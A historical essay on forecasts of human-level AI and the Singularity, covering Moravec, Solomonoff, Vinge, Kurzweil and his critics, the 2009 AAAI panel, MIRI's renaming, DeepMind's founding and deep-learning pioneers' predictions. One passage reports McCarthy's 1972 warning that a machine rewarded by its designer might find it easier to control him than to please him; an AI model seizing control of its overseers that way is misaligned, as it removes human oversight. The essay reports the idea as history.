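Some computer scientists and software engineers also avoided the term "artificial intelligence" at the field's low point, "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers", according to John Markoff's 2005 *New York Times* report, *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People*. This is the first clear case of distancing by renaming, because Markoff gives the motive as well as the behaviour. These people were distancing themselves from AI itself, as the Singularity was hardly known in computer science at the time. Markoff gives no figures in that passage, so his report is good evidence that the practice existed but not that most researchers took part.

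Other evidence of renaming is harder to interpret. In 1982, when British funders next made a major attempt to support the subject, they called it "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". The name would have made the subject more acceptable to anyone who remembered the Lighthill report, but it also accurately described expert systems. Names such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" likewise described real specialities, whose members had less and less reason to think of themselves as working on one problem. Lighthill had predicted something like this, expecting the parts of AI to join their areas of application over the next 25 years until the field broke up.

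McCarthy complained about the same change in an abstract written for a 1996 conference paper, *From Here to Human-Level AI*. He wrote that slow progress and the demand for products had led many people to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI. In slides from a later talk, McCarthy (2004) said that all the early workers had taken human level as the goal, and that industrial AI with limited aims "came along in the 1970s". He doubted that much of the short-term research was on any path to human-level AI, and noted that the people doing it didn't claim it was. This is a different reason for silence about dates, since people building programs for limited tasks, such as scheduling deliveries, had little reason to forecast human-level AI.

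### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted when human-level AI would arrive using a method that didn't require knowing how intelligence works. He estimated how much computing the brain does and worked out when computers could do as much. In 1998 he set out the method in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starting with the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job.

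1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals about edges and motion, and it processes roughly ten images per second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion, so one image takes 100 million instructions.
3. Ten images a second therefore take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to about 100 trillion instructions a second.

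The last step is the weakest, since it assumes that all brain tissue does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does. But if computing power per dollar doubles every two years, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is ten times too low makes the date only about seven years too early, and one a thousand times too low makes it twenty years too early.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children* Moravec had used a lower figure, 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 1998 he expected human-level AI by 2040 and machines far beyond human intelligence by 2050. The 2010 date was for the fastest hardware in the world, while the 2040 date was for machines that could think as well as people, which also need software and training. People who describe this as a delay from 2010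 to 2040, as many do, are therefore comparing two different things.

The hardware arrived ahead of schedule. Japan's Earth Simulator passed Moravec's 1988 figure in 2002, and an American supercomputer had passed his 1998 figure by 2005. Human-level AI did not follow, so hardware alone was clearly not sufficient. Moravec's method gave only the earliest date at which human-level AI might be possible, with no estimate of how much later the programs would come.

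He also had an explanation for the winters. He argued that the computing power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from about 1960 to 1990 because, although computers improved enormously, laboratories used the gains to buy cheaper machines for more people. If he was right, the failures of those decades were poor evidence about what AI could do with a thousand times as much computing power.

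### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and invented a general mathematical theory of prediction. His 1985 paper *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* estimated when AI would reach a series of milestones, ending with machines whose research ability far exceeded that of the whole computer science community. He also turned I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into a calculation of how long the explosion would take.

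His answer assumes that machines can do the research that improves computers and AI, that the speed of progress is proportional to the amount of research ability at work, and that a steady budget buys more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper. Under these assumptions, progress adds machine researchers, who speed up further progress.

Suppose that machines take two years to double their own research speed. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total time is

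2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 2 × 2 = 4 years.

Under the equation dx/dt = kx², doubling from any level x takes a time of 1/(2kx), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the tenth takes about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years. Solomonoff called the date when x reaches infinity the "infinity point", and it is a singularity of the equation in the strict mathematical sense.

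The sum is finite because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. Any fixed fraction below one would work, not only a half. If every doubling took 90% as long as the previous one, the total would be 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 years. Shorter and shorter times don't guarantee a finite total, though. If the doublings took 2 years, then 1 year, then 8 months, then 6 months, with the nth taking 2/n years, the total would grow without limit and there would be no infinity point.

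Two things could easily break the pattern. Ideas may get harder to find. If every doubling needed twice as much research as the last, machines working twice as fast would still take two years each time, and growth would be an ordinary exponential. Some steps, such as building a chip factory or running an experiment, may also have a minimum duration. If no doubling could take less than three months, the machines would be 32 times as fast after four years and would then improve 16-fold every year. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but their speed would not become infinite on any date.

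### Vinge, Minsky and the origin of the idea

Vernor Vinge gave the Singularity its name. In a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the result to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", but he gave no year. In 1993, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for about thirty years, he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast covered any route to intelligence greater than human, and he allowed that it might never happen.

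The word "singularity" came from outside the field of AI, since neither Vinge nor John von Neumann, whose remark about a "singularity" Vinge knew, was an AI researcher. The timing came partly from within the field, because Vinge based his thirty-year forecast largely on the trend in computer hardware, for which he cited Moravec.

Some AI researchers supported the ideas behind the Singularity, among them Minsky, who had won the Turing Award in 1969. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a 1994 essay for *Scientific American*, he answered yes and said that the robots would be our children. He proposed replacing worn-out parts of the body and brain, and eventually designing "mind-children", a term he took from Moravec, that would think a million times faster than people do. Half a minute would feel like a year to them. This is close to Vinge's Singularity, though Minsky didn't use the name. Few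 people used it in 1994, and I see no sign that he was avoiding it. The essay is good evidence that a leader of the field took the subject seriously.

McCarthy's 1972 letter to Michie is more surprising, because he is usually remembered for his caution. He thought that robots would not stay equal to people for long, because a machine as intelligent as a man would become much more intelligent "with just the next generation computer". He also considered systems that improve themselves in ways people don't understand, and warned that a machine rewarded by its designer might find it easier to control him than to please him. He thought the attempts at the time were too primitive to be dangerous.

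All of this appeared outside the field's journals. Solomonoff published in *Human Systems Management*, Moravec in a book for general readers, Minsky in a popular magazine, and McCarthy in a private letter. Solomonoff also spent most of his career outside universities and large laboratories, so he represents the mainstream less well than Minsky or McCarthy. An AI doctoral student in the 1990s who read only the technical literature could have graduated without encountering the idea.

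McCarthy did not accept every version of the Singularity idea. He told Michie that AI would let people understand the consequences of their choices much better than before, which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's claim that the future becomes unknowable. He also rejected the idea of accelerating change. In a 1979 speech, *The Real Computer Revolution*, he called it a "literary convention" that technology moves faster and faster, and argued that technology's effect on daily life had been slowing for some time.

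## 2000 to 2013: how AI researchers answered Kurzweil's Singularity

In 1979, John McCarthy had called the claim that technology moves faster and faster a literary convention. After 2000, the same claim became the best-known argument for the Singularity, mostly because of Ray Kurzweil. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* set out the core of the argument, and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* added detail and reached a large general audience. Reporters and the public then began asking AI researchers what they thought of it.

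### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Kurzweil argued that technological progress accelerates because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but he held that another then takes over. His main evidence was a plot of how much computing speed $1,000 could buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology to continue the trend, so he expected a sixth when chip-makers could no longer shrink transistors, which he thought would happen by 2019.

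He then applied the pattern to technology as a whole, where he thought the rate of progress doubled every decade. This gave him his most quoted claim, that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The number matches a sum in which each decade runs at the speed reached by its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

With smooth doubling the total is nearer 14,800 years, but the difference matters much less than the assumption that technology as a whole has a measurable rate of progress. Computing speed per dollar has a clear meaning, but for everything else Kurzweil relied on the time between major changes such as the wheel and the World Wide Web. People who make such lists tend to include more recent events than distant ones, which would make progress appear to accelerate even if it didn't.

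In the 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that imitating the functions of a brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2020. He expected the software to take longer, with researchers getting much of it by scanning the brain and copying its methods. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

Kurzweil set the Singularity at 2045 by comparing machines with all of humanity. Ten billion brains, each performing 10¹⁶ calculations per second, would together perform 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing capacity by the mid-2040s, when the world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing. Since $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000, the machines built in one year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

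Kurzweil's account does not require anything special to happen in 2045. The date is when a smooth curve crosses a level he chose, and a level a thousand times lower would have made it less than eight years earlier. He accepted that growth would stay finite and would look like a rupture only to people without enhanced brains. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) compares the Singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, which is difficult to see past, rather than to a point of infinity. He thought people could still say meaningful things about what lay beyond it, so he did not accept Vernor Vinge's stronger claim that the future becomes unknowable. His 2001 essay also includes I. J. Good's loop, in which scientists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would begin by finding ways to become more intelligent still. His Singularity therefore combines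 three ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky separated in 2007: accelerating change, an event horizon and an intelligence explosion.

The 2029 forecast is the easier of the two to check. In 2002 Kurzweil bet $10,000 on it against Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus. Under their rules, each of three judges questions the machine and three people for two hours each, and the machine has to fool at least two of the judges. Alan Turing's forecast for 2000 had allowed only five minutes of questioning. Kurzweil repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, 19 years after the first book, and is one of the few forecasters whose date for human-level AI has not moved.

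### Where the critics disagreed with him

In the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook that most university AI courses used, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig explained Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's Singularity. They then noted that exponential growth usually ends, since every other technology so far had followed an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil would reply that a new curve starts whenever an old one flattens. The five computing technologies he cited fit that pattern but don't guarantee a sixth. The passage is evidence that mainstream AI researchers discussed the Singularity.

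Most AI researchers who replied to Kurzweil were more concerned about software. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and built programs that make analogies, put more effort into the question than almost anyone else in the field. According to Chalmers, he organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. The Stanford event asked whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, a reference to Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec took part, as did John Holland, who had invented genetic algorithms, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had just published a warning about such machines in *Wired*.

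Hofstadter doubted Kurzweil's and Moravec's predicted dates and the methods behind them. In a 2005 essay he objected to extrapolating from hardware and to forecasts measured in decades. In 2007 he told *American Scientist* that their books mixed good ideas with rubbish so thoroughly that they were hard to separate. He did not prove the Singularity impossible, but in 2008 he said he doubted it would happen in the next couple of centuries, a view of the dates he reversed in 2023. Still, he did not want scientists to ignore the subject.

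Drew McDermott, who had chaired a 1984 panel on a possible "AI Winter", examined Kurzweil's case in 2006 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal in the field. He had written a book defending the view that the mind is a kind of computation, so he had no objection in principle to a thinking machine, but he objected to Kurzweil's argument. He argued that exponential progress in computing and brain scanning would give researchers more data, but not the theory they still needed of how the brain produces thought.

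Chalmers, a philosopher sympathetic to the Singularity, agreed with the critics here. He thought the history of AI showed that the main bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, though he gave it more than a 50% chance before 2100. He also restated Good's argument so that it didn't depend on specific dates, which meant that someone who found Kurzweil's dates absurd could still accept it. In his version, human-level AI arrives within centuries, and superintelligence follows within decades, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents this.

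### The complexity brake

The most detailed public exchange about 2045 came in October 2011, when *Technology Review* published "The Singularity Isn't Near" by Paul Allen and Mark Greaves. Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, was not a researcher but had founded an institute for brain science. Greaves was a computer scientist who worked for him. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, summarized their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. By its account, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch.

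Allen and Greaves thought that none of these would work by 2045. They doubted the brain route because of the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge to go further, so further progress gets harder. If each advance took 10% more work than the one before, the fifty-first would take about 117 times as much work as the first, and a laboratory with a hundred times its original computing power would still be advancing slightly more slowly than when it began. They argued that duplicating a brain didn't avoid the problem, because making a copy accurate enough to think would require knowing which details matter. They thought that AI built from scratch was too narrow and brittle to do the job.

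In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read his book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. His better replies used numbers. On one standard optimisation problem, computers had become about 43 million times faster in fifteen years, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 43,000 and hardware about 1,000. So software could also improve quickly, at least on well-defined problems. He also argued that the brain could not be as complicated as Allen thought. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million because so much of it repeats, and perhaps half of that describes the brain. The brain's design would then take up about 25 million bytes, less than many commercial programs.

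Kurzweil's genome argument is ingenious but proves less than he wanted. It limits how long a description of a newborn brain needs to be, but only if the reader also has the chemistry of a living cell to interpret it. A short description can be extremely hard to find, and an adult's abilities also depend on years of learning that the genome doesn't contain. The argument does weaken the claim that the brain must have endless unrelated parts, each needing its own theory.

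In hindsight, both sides paid too much attention to neuroscience. The broadly capable systems of the 2020s learned from huge amounts of text and images, and their builders didn't need a detailed theory of the brain or a scan of one. They built the systems from scratch, the approach Allen and Greaves thought least promising. Kurzweil was closer to the truth about how much additional computing power would help.

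### Doubts about the explosion itself

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the Singularity and asked well-known technologists and scientists for their views. Jeff Hawkins, who had designed the PalmPilot and later worked on theories of the neocortex, said that machines designing machines would never produce an exponential increase in intelligence. He thought intelligence came largely from experience and training, so a better-designed machine would still need time to learn. This is an objection to Good's argument, which requires each generation of machines to follow quickly from the last. Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law is named, called himself a sceptic. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in a coming Singularity, and said that being able to imagine a future is not evidence for it.

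These answers do not represent the view of AI researchers as a group. The magazine chose people because readers would recognise their names. Hofstadter's comment about a couple of centuries came from the same feature, but Moore was a chip-maker, Pinker was a psychologist, and Hawkins had founded a company and an institute outside the universities.

Rodney Brooks better represents AI researchers, because he had directed MIT's main AI laboratory until the year before. In an essay for the same issue he wrote that "the singularity will be a period, not an event". He expected machines to become more intelligent gradually, generation by generation, while people changed along with them, with no sudden moment when a general intelligence came to life. Brooks accepted that machines would eventually match people but disagreed about the speed. He was willing to use the word "singularity", and in 2007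 he had spoken at a conference organised by its advocates.

Other responses focused more on why people believed in the Singularity, or on how much priority it deserved. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, an essay from the special issue, compares the Singularity to paradise and observes that its enthusiasts tend to be computer specialists. The comparison explains at most why people hold the belief, and gives no reason to think it is false. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that people might have superintelligent AI and uploaded minds in a century. He thought this less likely than his fellow "nerds" supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or climate change. His point about neglecting these problems would hold even if the Singularity were quite likely.

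### The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

The nearest thing to an official position on the Singularity came from a panel on long-term futures run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the study in 2008 as AAAI president and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members including the two chairs. They were established, mainstream researchers, among them Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. David Waltz, one of the few people who had published a forecast of human-level AI in the 1970s or 1980s, led the group on ethics and law.

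AAAI asked the panel to consider the nature and timing of future successes, including machines that reach or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to concerns that people might lose control of them. The study's description cites both Good and Vinge. Nineteen of the panel's members met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA.

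In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman published the interim report of the *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported that the panel felt "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a "coming singularity", and about the fear that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. They described Kurzweil's writings as the best expression of a utopian view, contrasted that view with the fear of robot uprisings, and called both views "radical". The panel's group on these questions suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and directing attention to shorter-term problems. Some members wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly and to estimate how likely its different versions were.

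This statement is the best evidence from the period that mainstream researchers played the Singularity down. The panel rejected the idea by name and proposed to persuade others to worry about it less. The chairs mentioned a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but never explained it. They did say that AI scientists found the field's progress somewhat disappointing, which may have been much of the reason for that comfort. After a decade of slow improvement, it was easy in 2009 to feel that there was plenty of time.

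Public pressure seems to have been one reason for the study. Horvitz told The New York Times that the association would sooner or later have had to make a statement because of "the rising voice of the technorati" (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009). He said that technologists were replacing religion, with ideas that resonated "in some ways with the same idea of the Rapture". This comparison describes how believers feel, which is easier to dismiss than Good's argument. But Horvitz and his colleagues did not simply avoid the Singularity. He had got two dozen leading researchers to study the subject for several months, and they presented their conclusions to colleagues in July, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009), a major international AI conference.

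The panel was also less united than the summary suggests. David McAllester, a well-known machine-learning theorist, chaired the group on pace and control, which dealt with the intelligence explosion. Lance Fortnow (2009) described a conversation with him in *The Singularity*, a blog post published a few weeks before the interim report. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he thought the Singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected people to be able to converse easily with computers first, and later an "AI chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improved itself. He thought machines would need the chain reaction before they could do everything people can. Many forecasters in the 2020s likewise expect automated AI research to come before full human-level AI.

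McAllester's view is consistent with the word "overall", which allows for exceptions. Still, a respected researcher held this view, led the relevant group and discussed it openly, while the official text attributed such ideas to futurists and science-fiction writers. Fortnow, also a computer scientist, disagreed with McAllester, writing that people are more than Turing machines and would never see a Singularity.

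Horvitz and Selman promised a final report, but AAAI's page on the study has only the interim one. An academic book on the Singularity reprinted it three years later, still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). Both men later treated the subject as more pressing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the meeting, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. He added that many researchers had since changed their minds because machine perception had begun to work. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced a new long-term programme at Stanford University back to the panel. He listed the "intelligence explosion" among the questions it should study, though he also said that anxieties needed an answer even if they proved unwarranted.

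### The researchers who kept the goal

Some of the field's founders and senior figures thought their colleagues had given up too much of AI's original ambition. In 2003, Marvin Minsky complained that AI had been "brain-dead" since the 1970s. Nils Nilsson anticipated his colleagues' reaction in the title of his 2005 *AI Magazine* article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He proposed replacing Turing's conversational test with an employment test, under which a machine would reach human level when it could do most of the jobs that people do for pay. OpenAI later defined AGI in a similar way, in terms of economically valuable work. Nilsson wanted the field to aim again at general, teachable systems, and his argument did not rely on a Singularity.

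Younger researchers with less to lose chose a new name for work on machines with general abilities. In about 2002 Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had run an AI company called Webmind, was preparing a book of papers on the subject. He asked his contacts for a title, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him at Webmind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book came out in 2007, and a regular series of AGI conferences began the next year. It later emerged that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that could replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. Researchers adopted the term because of Goertzel and Legg, however.

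Goertzel and Legg wanted the new name, AGI, to distinguish their work from "narrow AI", the specialised programs that most of the field was building. The evidence suggests that they were not trying to avoid the word "Singularity". Goertzel worked for a time as research director of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, and used the word freely in his writing. AGI later became a useful term for people who preferred not to mention the Singularity.

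Legg finished his doctorate in 2008 with a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. In December 2009 he wrote on his blog that for the past ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in about 2025. When he worked out a full probability distribution, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the average was 2028 because he also gave some chance to the 2030s. His 90% range was 2018 to 2036. In June 2011, answering questions for the online forum LessWrong, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

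Legg's 2028 figure was an average in 2009 and a median in 2011. Between those years he became much less sure that human-level AI would arrive by the 2030s or 2040s. In 2009 he left about a 5% chance of arrival after 2036, and in 2011 he left 10% for after 2050 or never. He also told LessWrong that he would be convinced the goal was close if a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and carry its understanding from one game to another. He gave 2028 again in the 2020s, as his date for minimal AGI.

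Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, when both were doing research at University College London. Hassabis had a doctorate in neuroscience and hoped to use what he knew about the brain to build general AI. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Few ordinary investors would have funded a company that had no product and meant to spend many years on general intelligence, but the founders met a willing one through the Singularity movement. In August 2010, Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference in San Francisco, partly to meet Peter Thiel, an investor who had supported the institute. Hassabis has since said that he got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess instead of pitching the company. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first major investors.

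DeepMind was more discreet in public. Its early website described its work as general-purpose learning algorithms, which was accurate and would not alarm a machine-learning professor. Legg later told the journalist Cade Metz, for the 2021 book *Genius Makers*, that anyone who talked about general AI in those days would have seemed eccentric at best and delusional at worst. As a founder of a successful company, Legg had some reason to exaggerate his early isolation, and senior researchers on the AAAI panel could discuss human-level AI without damaging their careers. But they had tenure or secure jobs, and they mostly expressed doubt. A young researcher who said he was trying to build AGI within twenty years took a much bigger risk.

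### Why academics stayed away, and why the Singularity Institute changed its name

An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted Chalmers to write his paper on the subject. He wrote that one would expect the Singularity to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but that in practice it had not. Good was an eminent academic, but his article had gone largely unappreciated, and later discussion had taken place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. Chalmers suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" might be responsible, and called the resistance a shame. He listed a few exceptions, including Hofstadter, Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

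He offered this explanation with a "perhaps" and cited no survey. It is also incomplete, because academics, especially philosophers, write a great deal about speculative ideas. The other claims attached to the idea probably mattered too. Kurzweil's books combined Good's short argument with promises of merging with machines and escaping death, so a researcher who wanted to discuss the argument first had to explain that he didn't mean the rest. Chalmers's paper helped separate the two by setting out premises that critics could attack one at a time. Hofstadter and McDermott both commented on a draft, and the journal commissioned more than twenty replies.

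In December 2012 the institute sold its Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation that taught courses on new technologies and had close ties to Kurzweil. The sale also required the institute to give up its name. On 30 January 2013 it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and said it was changing to avoid confusion between the two organisations (MIRI, 2013). In the staff's market research, researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", so the staff chose a general one, like those of university laboratories.

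Luke Muehlhauser, who later wrote the Open Philanthropy review of early AI forecasts, was the institute's director at the time. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he told supporters that the community was now large enough for the institute to turn to research and hire qualified people. MIRI described this as a move away from "movement-building". A name that mathematicians and computer scientists could put on a CV would clearly be useful to an organisation trying to recruit them.

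Distancing was therefore a secondary motive, and the people doing it were advocates of the Singularity, not the mainstream researchers they hoped to attract. They kept the idea when they dropped the word. The mission statement still referred to "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", and Yudkowsky continued to write about the "intelligence explosion", Good's term for the idea. Some supporters welcomed the change. In the discussion of the announcement on LessWrong, *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one wrote that "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers strange associations.

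## 2013 to 2019: deep learning succeeds while most of its leaders keep human-level AI decades away

DeepMind's founders had committed early to neural networks, which most AI researchers still distrusted in 2010. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit adds up signals from the layer below, and numbers called weights determine how much each signal counts. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works out for every weight at once whether a slightly higher or lower value would bring the output closer to the right answer. Deep learning means training networks with many layers in this way.

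Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto, Yann LeCun at New York University and Yoshua Bengio at Montreal had worked on these methods through decades of neglect. Ford (2018) interviewed all three, and 20 other prominent people in AI, for *Architects of Intelligence*. LeCun told him that around 1980 reviewers would reject any paper that mentioned neural networks, and that Hinton and a colleague used code words for them in a 1983 paper. All three had seen their method go in and out of fashion, which gave them good reason to be careful about promises.

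### What deep learning achieved

In 2012 two of Hinton's students entered ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. Their network got about 15% of the images wrong, against 26% for the runner-up. Hinton told Ford that within two years computer-vision researchers had all switched to neural networks for recognising objects. By 2015 a Google network had an error rate of 4.8%, slightly lower than the 5% error rate of people who took the test, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

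Some experts underestimated how fast deep learning would progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research for machines to describe what a picture shows. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network only associated objects with words and didn't understand what it saw. He added that human intelligence might be the same thing, and that if so, he was wrong.

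In 2013 a DeepMind deep learning system learned to play seven Atari video games with no instruction except to improve its score. It beat all earlier algorithms at six and played three better than people do. In March 2016 the company's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, which causes a severe form of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had blamed for AI's failures. AlphaGo's networks learned to identify promising moves and positions, and the program searched only those.

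### The abilities the leaders found missing

The Atari system met only half of the condition that Shane Legg had set in 2011 for believing that human-level AI was close. It learned games from raw input, but it could not transfer what it learned from one game to another, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, Demis Hassabis listed transfer between tasks among the unsolved problems, along with long-range planning, knowledge about the world and the ability to wait for a reward, all of which a five-year-old has to some degree.

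LeCun and Bengio described similar gaps to Ford in 2018. LeCun pointed out that a person learns to drive in about 15 hours without crashing, while a car that learned purely by trial and error would have to drive off a cliff 10,000 times. AlphaGo's kind of learning needed more games than all of humanity had played in 3,000 years. He thought that people learn faster because they already know how the world works, mostly from watching it as babies, and that nobody knew how to give machines this knowledge. Bengio stressed cause and effect. Someone who has never had a car accident can imagine one and work out what to do, but the systems of the time did badly in situations unlike their training examples. He also doubted that a computer could learn what words mean from text alone, without linking them to real things.

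Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team and then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, complained that a computer needs thousands of labelled pictures to learn to recognise a coffee mug, though no parent points out thousands of mugs to a child. Hinton expected reasoning to come late. He also noted that a program trained to predict the next word in a text needs no extra labels, because the next word is the label. LeCun (2026) says in *Learning Abstractions* that he had advocated this general approach, called self-supervised learning, for many years. The leaders therefore already had a partial answer to the need for labelled data, the gap that most of them named.

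LeCun thought the breakthrough in learning by observation might come in two years and need ten more to work well, or might not come for ten or twenty years. But he put AGI 50 or perhaps 100 years away, which left at least 30 years for problems he couldn't name. He compared these problems to mountains hidden behind the first one.

### What Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Ng forecast

Hinton's best-known forecast from these years comes from a conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the same Royal Society meeting was ending. Hinton said he did not expect AI for decades, "No sooner than 2070", and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He seems to have meant that controlling AI was hopeless, rather than building it. Bostrom had complained that day about people who thought it was probably hopeless to try to control AI, and when he asked Hinton what he meant, Hinton said that political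 systems would use AI to terrorise people.

In 2018 Ford asked Hinton when a machine might pass a Turing test lasting two hours instead of five minutes. Hinton saw a reasonable probability that it would happen in 10 to 100 years, and a very small one that it would happen before the end of the next decade. He clearly disagreed with Ray Kurzweil, who had bet that a machine would pass a nearly identical test, with two-hour interviews, by 2029. It is less clear that Hinton had changed his mind since 2015. The earliest date he allowed was now about four decades earlier, but his 2015 remark was about "AI" in general and his 2018 answer was about a conversation.

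Hinton was cautious about human-level AI for technical reasons. He rejected the idea that deep learning was mostly hype, since it already recognised speech and translated text on a large scale. But he doubted that AI would arrive as a single general-purpose machine like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, because he expected systems to become far better than people at some things while staying worse at others. He later changed his view of when human-level AI would arrive, and called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks" in The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

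Bengio refused to give Ford a date. "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," he said, adding only that human-level AI would not come in the next few years. He thought nobody could know how many breakthroughs were still needed.

In Piatetsky (2014), *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that AI researchers had always underestimated the difficulty of the problem. He compared research to driving fast in thick fog on what feels like a highway but is really a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He named five earlier waves, from perceptrons to support vector machines (a method that outperformed neural networks in the 1990s), and said that excitement and a backlash had followed each one. Besides the difficulty of the problem, he worried about funding. In 2018 he told Ford he hoped for a convincing breakthrough "before the people funding all this research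 get tired", as they had in previous decades.

Ng's comparison with Mars is the most quoted remark of the four, usually in a shortened form. He made it in an interview for the website Fusion, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. The interview was published by February 2015, when Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) linked to it. Ng said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but it wasn't productive to work on it yet. The one-line version, that worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, comes from a March 2016 conference reported in Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). It leaves out his concession that the problem might become real. Ng also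 wrote a version about "evil superintelligence" for *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*.

None of these is a forecast of human-level AI. In the 2015 interview, Ng was talking about AI that turns evil when he said "hundreds" or "thousands" of years. When the reporter asked about the next 40 years, he said only that human-level AI needed "significantly different algorithms". He gave hundreds or thousands of years for general intelligence in *Stanford's Robot Makers*, an undated Stanford News interview. By 2018 he was less definite. He told Ford that he really didn't know, and that there was a good chance AGI would come after his lifetime.

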